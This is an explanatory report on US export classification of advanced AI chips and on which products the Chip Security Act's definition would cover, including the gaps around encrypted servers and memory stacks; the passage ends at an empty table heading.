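# Which AI chips and vendors the Chip Security Act and related bills would cover

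## How US export rules classify AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to verify their location. By November 2026, Congress was negotiating it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill covers chips with the export codes 3A090 or 3A001.z, computers and other products with the codes 4A090 or 4A003.z, and certain related products, but it doesn't list specific chips or companies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025, *Chip Security Act*). The codes come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Whether Nvidia, AMD or a start-up would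 have to comply therefore depends mostly on which code each of its products carries, which its export lawyers have usually already determined.

### From product to code, and from code to licence

Exporters classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a formal ruling. Chip makers commonly publish their classification codes so that distributors don't have to repeat the work. The exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR", a category that covers goods inside the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and some foreign goods that depend on US technology or tools. If it is, the exporter looks for a matching entry in *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

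Each entry on that list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category: 3 is electronics, 4 is computers, and 5 is telecommunications and "information security", which in practice mostly means encryption. The letter gives the type of item, with A for hardware, D for software and E for technology. So 3A090 is an entry for electronic hardware, and 4A090 is an entry for computers. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry gets the label EAR99.

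An item can have an ECCN without needing a licence. Each ECCN entry lists reasons for control (regional stability and anti-terrorism for 3A090), and the exporter has to check those reasons against the destination, the customer and the intended use. For example, a US distributor might ship Nvidia's H100, a datacenter chip under paragraph .a of 3A090, to three buyers in December 2026.

Whether a distributor needs a licence to export a 3A090.a chip depends on the buyer's location and ownership. If the buyer is a German company in Germany, the destination triggers no licence requirement, because *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, abolished a worldwide one. If the buyer is in Germany but its parent company is Chinese, the shipment does need a licence. This requirement applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate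 parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (Holland & Knight, 2026). A shipment to a buyer in Malaysia also needs a licence, because the November rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from that last requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

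BIS can also require a licence for a product that no advanced-chip entry covers, by sending a company what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter that names the product. The letter does not change the product's ECCN.

Under the Chip Security Act, a chip's classification code would determine whether it needs location verification, even if its export requires no licence. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) posted in August 2025 would have the Commerce Department require location verification on a covered product before its export to any foreign country. The H100 bound for the German company would therefore need location verification, although nobody needs permission to ship it there. People who hold a licence or other authorization would have a separate notification duty.

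### Two measures of a chip

Two numbers do most of the work in 3A090. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which the Commerce Control List defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate takes three numbers and computes A × B + C, and running a neural network consists largely of repeating this calculation. Datasheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the datasheet's TOPS or teraflops figure by the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication.

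Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use numbers of different precision on the same scale. In the List's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 teraflops at 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Under the List, the peak rate is assumed to be the highest one the manufacturer advertises, so an exaggerated claim could in principle push a chip over a threshold.

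The exporter calculates TPP from a chip's speed on dense matrices. Many AI chips can also skip some of the zeros in a "sparse" matrix, and vendors often advertise the resulting speed, which is often double the dense one. Someone reading a datasheet quickly can mistake the sparse figure for the one TPP uses.

The second number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

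A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The "applicable" area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries introduced around the 16/14-nanometre generation. Memory stacks beside the processor and logic made on older planar processes don't count, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap old silicon to the package.

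The version of the H100 that plugs into large servers has a dense rate of about 1,979 teraflops in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and a die area of about 814 mm².

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, and half the speed times twice the length gives the same TPP. Someone who used the sparse FP8 rate of about 3,958 teraflops would get 31,664, twice the right answer. (For the H100 the mistake would not change the code. For a chip near a threshold it could.)

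BIS recently began applying TPP to data centers as well as individual chips. Classification has traditionally governed physical shipments. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data center supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

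### What 3A090 covers

Paragraph .a is the top tier, and a chip can fall under it in two ways. Under 3A090.a.1, a TPP of 4,800 or more is enough, whatever the die size. Under 3A090.a.2, a chip needs a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100's figures are more than three times the thresholds in both tests.

Paragraph .b catches a band below that. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The two paragraphs are easier to see together. This table leaves aside the exemption for chips not meant for datacenters:

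| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | outside | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| Below 1,600 | outside | outside | outside | outside |

Under the density tests, a chip with a bigger die may face lighter controls than an equally fast chip with a smaller one. For example, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 on a 300 mm² die, which puts it in 3A090.a. On a 500 mm² die, the density is 4.0 and the chip falls in 3A090.b. On a 700 mm² die, the density is 2.9 and the chip is outside both paragraphs. The tests make sense because buyers can link many small, dense chips into a powerful system even if no single chip reaches a TPP of 4,800. A threshold on TPP alone would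 miss those chips.

If a vendor disables parts of an 814 mm² die without changing the die's size, the chip drops out of 3A090.a as soon as its TPP falls below 4,800, because its density is then just under 5.92. It stays in 3A090.b until its TPP falls below 2,400. At that point its density is about 2.9, too low for the second test in paragraph .b, so neither paragraph covers the chip.

Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. It applies to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack or package. The paragraph covers memory shipped separately. If the memory has been packaged with a processor and the main function of the result is processing, the exporter classifies the whole package as a processor. A reference to "3A090" without a paragraph letter also includes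 separate memory stacks, which cannot compute and are made by different companies than the processors.

A chip's classification does not depend on who designed it or what the designer calls it, so the same two calculations apply to a cloud company's in-house accelerator and an Nvidia GPU. A note to paragraphs .a and .b gives examples of chips they can cover, including graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, in-memory processors, programmable logic devices and application-specific chips.

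Foundries do get special treatment, because a factory that etches or packages a chip for someone else may not know what the chip can do. Note 1 to 3A090.a therefore sets up a presumption. When a foundry or a packaging company exports an advanced logic chip (broadly, one on a 16/14-nanometre process or below), it must presume that the chip is 3A090.a and meant for datacenters. In the August 2026 text of the List it can rebut this in three ways:

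- A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that meets certain conditions on location and reporting, attests to the chip's TPP and performance density.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same attestation about transistors.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028. A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors per square millimetre its process can produce.

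This presumption binds only the foundry or packager. When Nvidia exports its own finished chip, it calculates whether the chip meets the 3A090 thresholds. But a fairly ordinary chip can be classified as 3A090.a for one leg of its journey because nobody produced the right attestation, and a law that refers to chips "classified under" 3A090 leaves some room for argument about whether it covers that chip.

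### The datacenter note

A fast gaming graphics card can have a TPP well above 1,600 on a compact die, so many such cards would meet 3A090's numerical thresholds. Note 2 excludes most of them because paragraphs .a and .b do not apply to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

Both conditions have to hold. A gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 is outside 3A090 even if its density is 8, but the same chip sold under a datacenter product name falls under 3A090.a. The word "or" means that marketing alone is enough, so a chip designed for desktop computers meets the datacenter test if the company later advertises it for server racks. The notes to 3A090 give no measurement for settling doubtful cases, so the seller's engineering plans and advertising become evidence of which code applies.

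The exemption does not apply above 4,800. A gaming or workstation chip that fast stays in 3A090.a, but it can use two licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which let a company export without applying for an individual licence if it meets their conditions. Under NAC, the company tells BIS in advance about shipments to China and similar destinations. Datacenter chips in 3A090.b can also use both exceptions, but datacenter chips in 3A090.a, which BIS worries about most, cannot use either.

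The rules ease controls on non-datacenter chips in two ways. A chip with a total processing performance below 4,800 is not classified under 3A090 and typically falls under an entry such as 3A991, which carries only anti-terrorism controls. A chip at 4,800 or above keeps the 3A090 classification, but is easier to export than a datacenter chip. The difference may matter little to an exporter, but it determines whether a statute that defines its coverage by classification code applies to the chip.

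Under Note 4, a computer does not fall under the advanced-computing entries just because it contains a chip that Note 2 exempts. For example, an exempt graphics chip does not make a gaming laptop a controlled computer.

### Computers and the .z paragraphs

4A090 applies the same thresholds to products that contain the chips. Paragraph 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components with at least one chip that meets the limits of 3A090.a, and 4A090.b does the same for 3A090.b. The thresholds apply to each chip rather than to the machine's total TPP. For example, 4A090 does not cover a server with eight chips of TPP 1,500, even though they total 12,000, because none of the chips reaches even the lowest threshold.

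Many AI products carry neither 3A090 nor 4A090, however, because they also fit an older entry on the List. BIS deals with these through the .z paragraphs. A .z paragraph is a sub-entry for products that belong to that older entry and also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds. There are nine:

| Paragraph | What the parent entry covers |
|---|---|
| 3A001.z | Electronic components with certain controlled characteristics |
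| 4A003.z | High-performance digital computers and their assemblies |
| 4A004.z | Unusual computer designs, such as systolic-array, neural and optical computers |
| 4A005.z | Systems for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software |
| 5A002.z | Hardware that uses encryption to keep data confidential |
| 5A004.z | Hardware for defeating or bypassing information security |
| 5A992.z | Other information-security hardware, including mass-market encryption products |
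| 5D002.z | Information-security software |
| 5D992.z | Other information-security software, including mass-market products |

The Category 5 rows matter a lot in practice because modern datacenter hardware uses encryption extensively. A processor may encrypt its memory so that the cloud operator cannot read a customer's data, and a server normally encrypts traffic on its network links. The Commerce Control List has controlled strong encryption, in Part 2 of Category 5, for much longer than it has controlled AI chips, and exporters must check any product with encryption functions against those entries. A product containing a chip that meets the 3A090 limits falls under 5A002.z if it fits 5A002, or under 5A992.z if it qualifies for the lighter treatment of mass-market encryption.

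Two accelerators with identical TPP and density can therefore carry different codes because one of them has an encryption engine. This makes little difference for licensing, because BIS writes its advanced-computing controls to cover the .z items alongside the main entries. For instance, the data-center control of November 2026 covers 3A090 (apart from high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the related .z items. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives 5A002.z and 5A992.z as examples. The difference could matter a great deal for a bill that names codes one by one. The four codes named in the May 2025 text include two .z paragraphs but none from Category 5, so coverage of a good deal of hardware depends on the bill's clause for related products.

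High-bandwidth memory does not affect whether a product belongs in a .z paragraph, because Note 4 excludes the 3A090.c parameters from that decision.

### How the entries came about, and whether they have moved

BIS can change these entries by regulation, without a vote in Congress, so the coverage of any law that uses the codes can change too.

The codes date from October 2022, when BIS first controlled advanced computing chips and computers containing them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The original 3A090 used a different test, which combined a processing threshold with a communication threshold. A chip was covered only if it could move 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The regional-stability control applied only to China, and BIS generally reviewed licence applications with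 a presumption of denial. Nvidia avoided the controls by selling chips in China with links below the communication threshold but much the same processing power.

BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old paragraph .a and its four sub-paragraphs with the present .a and .b. It dropped transfer rate from the test and added performance density. The 2022 rule had also used a catch-all for any other item on the List that met or exceeded the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters. The 2023 rule replaced the catch-all with the nine .z paragraphs so that exporters could find the control in the entry for their own product.

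In December 2024, BIS also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, under 3A090.c, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own semiconductor industry.

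Two more rules appeared on consecutive days in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, or *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the matching .z items worldwide. It also created a new code, 4E091, for the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of certain advanced AI models. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised 3A090.a and added the presumption for foundries as Note 1. In February BIS corrected the due-diligence rule to fix the licence requirements shown in 3A090.

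In May 2025, the month sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. For the next year and a half, the printed Commerce Control List did not match actual practice. As late as August 2026, the entry for 3A090.a still showed a licence requirement for every destination.

In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review by BIS. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and there are further conditions, such as commercial availability in the United States. The rule amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations but not the Commerce Control List in part 774, so an H200 that BIS allows into China is still classified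 under 3A090.a.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the List in April 2026, but only to move a deadline in the foundry presumption from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

The November 2026 rule amends part 774. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, deletes 4E091, and replaces the worldwide licence requirement for the top tier with one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five added countries. It also leaves fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption for chips whose designers are in places that face a licence requirement. Following an executive order, the rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes any change to the TPP or density thresholds.

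In 2025 and 2026, BIS created one ECCN and later deleted it, and rewrote the notes and licence tables around 3A090. The numerical thresholds that separate controlled from uncontrolled processors have not changed since October 2023. A datacenter chip that met 3A090.a then still meets it in December 2026, even if its maker's chances of getting a licence have changed.

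## The Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May 2025 as S. 1705. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The full text of the House bill appears in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The two bills define covered products in identical words. The main difference is that the Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to work with the Secretary of Defense on any further security requirements, while the House bill would have Commerce act alone.

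Both bills open with the aims of their sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, who wanted to protect exported chips from theft and diversion, help the government detect smuggling, and keep US technology at the foundation of AI worldwide. They presented location verification partly as a way to sell more chips abroad, because if Commerce could detect smuggling, it could relax some export controls and allow partner countries "streamlined and larger shipments". A definition that served those aims would cover the hardware smugglers move, in the form they move it. The May 2025 text does this only if Commerce and the courts read one vague phrase broadly.

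### Three ways to be a covered product

The bill's term for what the duty applies to is "covered integrated circuit product". The definition has three alternative parts, or limbs, and a product has to fit only one of them:

- (A) an integrated circuit under 3A090 or 3A001.z;
- (B) a computer or other product under 4A090 or 4A003.z;
- (C) an integrated circuit, a computer, or a product containing either, under a code that is "a successor or substantially similar" to those four.

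The bill takes its performance threshold and datacenter test from the Commerce Control List, so a gaming chip that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 also falls outside part (A).

The same definition would determine which products any later requirements cover. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to assess whether covered products need additional safeguards, such as ways to verify what work a chip is doing or to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. It would then have two years to require any it judged appropriate.

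Limb (B) extends the bill to companies that build machines around other companies' chips. For example, Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L* is a server with eight Nvidia B200 or H200 GPUs. If it falls under 4A090 or 4A003.z, Dell could not export it without location verification. The bill does not specify who has to install the mechanism, so Dell might rely on firmware that Nvidia had already installed in the GPUs or add a mechanism to the server itself. Supermicro is in the same position, and its servers are central to a large smuggling case. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to divert them to China. The prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Fortune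 (2026) identified it as Supermicro and the GPUs as H200s and B200s.

### Which codes real products carry

The bill names two of the nine .z paragraphs. BIS uses a longer list when it wants to cover AI hardware. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, has the BIS rule on licence applications for "Artificial Intelligence commodities", under which applicants must attach a purchase order. That rule applies to 3A090.a, 4A090.a and seven .z paragraphs. Five of the seven are missing from the bill: 4A004.z, 4A005.z, 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z. (The remaining two .z paragraphs, 5D002.z and 5D992.z, cover software. They could not fit any of the limbs, because each limb requires a circuit, a computer or a product containing one.)

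The most important omissions are the encryption codes 5A002.z and 5A992.z. Manufacturers have long classified ordinary computers as encryption products. A table from Dell (2019) lists several Inspiron laptops under 5A992.c, the code for mass-market encryption hardware. AI servers can also be classified as encryption products, under the .z paragraphs.

Two criminal cases in Houston show this happening. BIS special agents filed affidavits in late 2025 against people whom they accused of helping to smuggle Nvidia hardware to China. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gave the court these codes:

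| Product | Code | Does limb (A) or (B) name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 80GB SXM4 GPU | 3A090.a | Yes, (A) |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs | 4A090.a | Yes, (B) |
| Nvidia H200 baseboards | 4A090.a | Yes, (B) |
| Nvidia HGX A100 eight-GPU products and baseboards | 4A090.a | Yes, (B) |
| Supermicro SuperServers 420GP-TNAR and 420GP-TNAR+, with A100 baseboards | 5A002.z | No |
| Supermicro A+ servers, with A100 baseboards | 5A002.z | No |

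A baseboard is the large circuit board that connects several GPUs inside a server.

The H100 meets the thresholds of 3A090.a, and guides such as the Compute Law Blog classify it there, so the affidavit's code for it may look wrong. Fox probably used 4A090.a because Nvidia sells the H100 as a module, with the processor mounted on a board, and 4A090 covers assemblies that contain a controlled chip. The affidavit isn't entirely consistent, though, because the A100 SXM4 is also a module. The choice of code doesn't matter for the bill, because limbs (A) and (B) name both codes.

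The Supermicro codes matter because they describe complete AI servers that need a licence for China, yet neither limb lists their code. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives the same codes in almost the same words, so the two affidavits should be treated as one piece of evidence. An agent's affidavit is not a formal classification ruling, but it shows how BIS's own investigators classify these machines under oath.

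IBM's published table lists three codes for hardware at the 3A090 or 4A090 performance level: 4A090.a, 5A002.z and 5A992.z. Of these, the bill names only 4A090.a. Instead of a table, NVIDIA offers a search by part number that accepts up to 25 values at a time. Buyers can look up a particular product, but they cannot easily see how much of the company's range carries an encryption code.

On this evidence, limbs (A) and (B) would cover Nvidia's GPUs and baseboards but miss at least some of the finished servers that contain them. Data centers buy many of their GPUs inside finished servers, so the gap could be large. None of these documents gives shipment volumes by code, so there's no good way to estimate the gap as a percentage.

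If Nvidia sells GPUs to a server maker in California, the GPUs don't need location verification yet because the sale is domestic. Suppose the server maker then builds them into a server that encrypts its data, classifies it under 5A002.z and ships it to Taiwan. The exported item is now the server, and limbs (A) and (B) don't list its code. Many of the servers in the New York case allegedly followed this shipping route: they were assembled in the US, sent to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then sent to Southeast Asia. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't include their codes. If Supermicro classified them as Fox classified its A100 servers, the largest alleged diversion of AI servers in the report's period would have involved a code missing from the bill.

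Nvidia might still choose to install location verification in every GPU, including those in the omitted servers, because it also exports GPUs as modules and may not want to maintain two versions. But if the mechanism were software, Nvidia could activate it only on the products that legally needed it.

### Does limb (C) fill the gap?

The word "successor" in limb (C) is fairly easy to apply. If BIS moved advanced chips from 3A090 to a new code, the new code would be a successor and the duty would continue. "Substantially similar" is harder to apply because the omitted codes already existed when the sponsors introduced the bill.

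On a narrow reading, limb (C) leaves out the encryption codes. The drafters evidently knew about the .z paragraphs, because they named two of them, and courts often infer that when drafters list some members of a group, they mean to leave out the rest. If the drafters had wanted to include all the .z paragraphs, they could have copied the wording the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used in January 2025, when it described its controls as applying to 3A090.a and 4A090.a "and the corresponding .z items". On this reading, "substantially similar" would cover codes that BIS created later to do the same job as 3A090 without formally replacing it.

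The narrow reading also draws support from the breadth of the encryption codes, which cover much more than AI hardware, because limb (C) compares codes rather than products. If 5A992 as a whole counted as similar to 4A090, exporters would need location verification for the Inspiron laptops in Dell's table.

The broad reading has a good answer to the laptop problem. The bill treats "3A001.z" and "4A003.z" as classification numbers in their own right, so it is natural to compare individual paragraphs. An ordinary laptop falls under 5A992.c, while 5A992.z covers only products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds. If anything is substantially similar to 4A090, a paragraph built on its thresholds should be. The licensing rules also match. According to Fox, BIS controls 5A002.z products for the same reasons as 3A090.a and 4A090.a products, and exports of all three to China need a licence under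 the same provision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups these codes together. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) states that "advanced computing items" include 3A090, 4A090 and related .z items, and gives a sub-paragraph of 5A002.z as an example. That answer concerned enforcement guidance from May 2026, not the bill, so it is only indirect evidence of what "substantially similar" would mean. BIS wrote it because someone had asked whether the guidance covered .z items, which suggests that at least one exporter was unsure.

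The broad reading seems better because it gives "substantially similar" an effect from the day of enactment and fits the sponsors' aim of tracking hardware that smugglers want. It would cover 5A002.z and 5A992.z and, by the same reasoning, 4A004.z, 4A005.z and 5A004.z. Still, a company could reasonably argue that its servers fall outside the duty, and the drafters could have prevented that argument by listing a few more codes in limbs (A) and (B).

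Limb (C) is also grammatically ambiguous, and one reading could make it much wider. It covers "a product containing an integrated circuit or computer that is classified" under a similar code. The words after "that" could describe the whole product or just the circuit inside it. If they describe the circuit, a server could qualify because of its chips, whatever the server's own code. This reading would solve the encryption problem, but it fits badly with export classification practice, since an exporter normally classifies the item it is shipping and not each part inside.

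### Who would decide

Exporters classify their own products, so they would be the first to decide whether the bill covers a product. A server maker could conclude that its machine belongs under 5A002.z, read limb (C) narrowly, and ship without location verification. An encryption feature could even benefit the company if the feature moved a product from 4A090 to a code the bill doesn't name.

In practice, most exporters would look to BIS for guidance. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce must impose the requirement, so Commerce would have to write rules, which could list the codes that count as substantially similar. The bill neither requires such a list nor sets criteria for similarity. If BIS included the encryption codes, a server maker could challenge the rule in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation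 of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. If BIS listed only the four named codes, few companies would have reason to sue for a broader requirement, and the gap would probably last until Congress or BIS closed it.

Classification under the bill also can't depend on what an exporter writes on the shipping form. Fox alleges that the smugglers in the Houston case described GPUs as "adapters" and "contactor controllers" in export paperwork. The hardware still fell under 3A090.a or 4A090.a, so the location verification duty would have applied to it, although people willing to lie about the product might also try to disable the verification.

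### Memory chips that cannot report a location

Limb (A) is too wide in one respect, because it includes all of 3A090, even paragraph .c on high-bandwidth memory, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had added about five months before Cotton introduced the bill. The heading of 3A090 describes everything in the entry as integrated circuits, so a separate memory stack fits the wording of limb (A).

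The main makers of these stacks are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Read literally, the bill would prevent Micron from shipping a controlled stack from the United States to a packaging plant in Taiwan unless the stack had location verification. The Korean companies could face the same restriction, because a shipment from South Korea to Taiwan would count as a reexport if the stacks were subject to the EAR. They could be subject to it under a foreign direct product rule, for example, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods because they were made with US technology or tools.

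A memory stack is poorly suited to location verification because it has no network connection of its own and can't respond to a server that checks location. A company could perhaps comply by putting a tracking device on the shipping container, because the bill's definition of "chip security mechanism" includes physical security. But the device would only track the container, so it would no longer help once a packaging company had taken out the stack and joined it to a processor.

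The bill requires Commerce to use location verification techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. BIS could argue that no such technique exists for memory stacks and exempt them. But the phrase limits only the techniques Commerce can use, and the bill still requires location verification on "any" covered product. A strict reader could conclude that a stack with no feasible mechanism could not be exported at all.

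The sponsors probably didn't intend this. None of their stated aims concerns memory in particular, and BIS's own rule on AI commodities names 3A090.a instead of the whole entry. Limiting limb (A) to paragraphs .a and .b would have solved the problem while still covering the slower datacenter processors in paragraph .b, which can at least run software that helps verify their location.

### What triggers the duty

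Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require location verification on a covered product before anyone exports, reexports or transfers it within a foreign country. The bill takes the meaning of these terms from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind much of the EAR. Roughly:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a server that goes from California to Germany.
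- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the same server going from Germany to Poland.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as a sale from one German company to another.

The duty would apply to exports to any country, including allies such as Canada and Japan as well as China, whether or not the export requires a licence. There is no exemption for temporary exports, repairs or companies moving servers to their own data centers abroad. The main exclusion is sales inside the United States.

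The Houston case shows why the sponsors might have wanted the duty to apply to exports that need no licence. According to Fox, the smugglers falsely declared that goods were for customers in the US or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, to which exports needed no licence at the time. One Houston company allegedly bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs, some of which travelled to China through Singapore and Malaysia. A duty limited to licensed exports would not have covered shipments with a convincing false destination, or accurately declared shipments that someone later diverted.

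Designing a new chip usually takes years, so with a 180-day deadline, Commerce's first requirement would probably rely on software or firmware for existing chips. The requirement would apply regardless of when a chip was made. An A100 made in 2021 and still in the United States when the rule took effect would need location verification before its owner could ship it abroad. The bill also refers to reexports and in-country transfers, so it would apply to some resales of chips already outside the United States.

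### The narrower duty to report

The bill's reporting duty applies to fewer people. It binds anyone who has received "a license or other authorization" under the Export Control Reform Act to export, reexport or transfer a covered product. Such a person would have to tell the head of BIS promptly on obtaining credible information that:

- the product is somewhere other than the location in the application;
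- someone has diverted it to a different user;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location.

If a distributor needed no licence to ship H100s to Germany and later learned that the chips were in Shenzhen, this provision would not require it to tell anyone. There would also be no licence application to compare the location with.

The bill is less clear about exports made under a licence exception. It refers to a person who "has received" an authorization and to locations specified in an application. That wording fits a licence that BIS grants individually much better than an exception that an exporter invokes on its own, although export lawyers often treat an exception as a form of authorization.

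This limit could matter in the cases that worry the sponsors. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York alleges that neither the defendants nor the server manufacturer ever had a licence to send the servers to China. If the manufacturer also needed no authorization for the declared buyer in Southeast Asia, the reporting duty would not have applied to it. The office also alleges that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to fool an audit by the manufacturer's compliance team. Employees who discovered the dummy servers would be well placed to report them, but the bill would require them to do so only if their company had an authorization for the real servers.

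Commerce's other powers have a similar mismatch. It could check the location and ownership of any covered product abroad and keep a record of every product's location and current user. But the bill lets it demand information for that record only from people with a licence or other authorization. Many chips go to countries where no licence is needed, and Commerce would have to get information about them some other way.

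### Early criticism

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticised the bill soon after its introduction. It argued that location verification would create new weaknesses in chips that American and allied governments, armed forces and hospitals also use. The bill wouldn't require anything on chips that stay in the United States, but the Center argues that manufacturers sell the same chips everywhere, so a hacker who learned to exploit the mechanism abroad could use the method at home. This is plausible, and it means the bill could affect the security of chips it doesn't legally cover. The argument would be weaker if manufacturers could leave the mechanism off in domestic products.

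The Center also pointed out that old chips would keep their weaknesses even if Congress or BIS later updated the definition. An amendment can quickly exempt a product from the duty, but it doesn't change the chips already running in data centers.

Some of the Center's other claims go beyond the bill's text. The Center described the bill as applying to American-made chips and American manufacturers. The definition has no nationality requirement for either, although American companies design most of the best-known products it would cover. The Center also warned that manufacturers would in effect have to install a "kill switch". The bill would make Commerce study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and Commerce could later require a kill switch, but the bill would not require one from the start.

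Another objection is that a chip's location wouldn't tell BIS who is using it. The Center noted that a server in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Both would pass a test that only checked whether the server was in Singapore. The bill's reporting duty partly addresses this because it covers diversion to a different user as well as to a different place, but it wouldn't apply to sales without a licence or other authorization.

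The sponsors argue in the bill that better detection would let the United States export more. Commerce would have to recommend, in annual reports, where it could relax export controls for products with the additional safeguards. The bill also requires a study of costs, effects on performance and possible new vulnerabilities, which are close to the Center's main concerns. But the study would come too late to affect the first requirement, because Commerce would have to impose location verification within 180 days and would have a year to finish the study. The study is also about additional safeguards, so Commerce could complete it without testing whether location verification had made the chips less secure.

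## How the definition was rewritten, July 2025 to December 2026

Between July 2025 and June 2026, House drafters widened the Chip Security Act's list of export codes so that it clearly includes encrypted AI servers, which the May 2025 text arguably did not cover. They also narrowed the uses the bill covers, which excludes fast gaming cards that the May 2025 text would have covered. In early December 2026, Congress was still negotiating the final wording.

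The rewriting had begun by 15 July 2025, the date on the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An ANS, or "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces the whole text of a bill. Six weeks later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) adapted that draft for the year's defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a much-changed version for the next defense bill.

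| | May 2025 text | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
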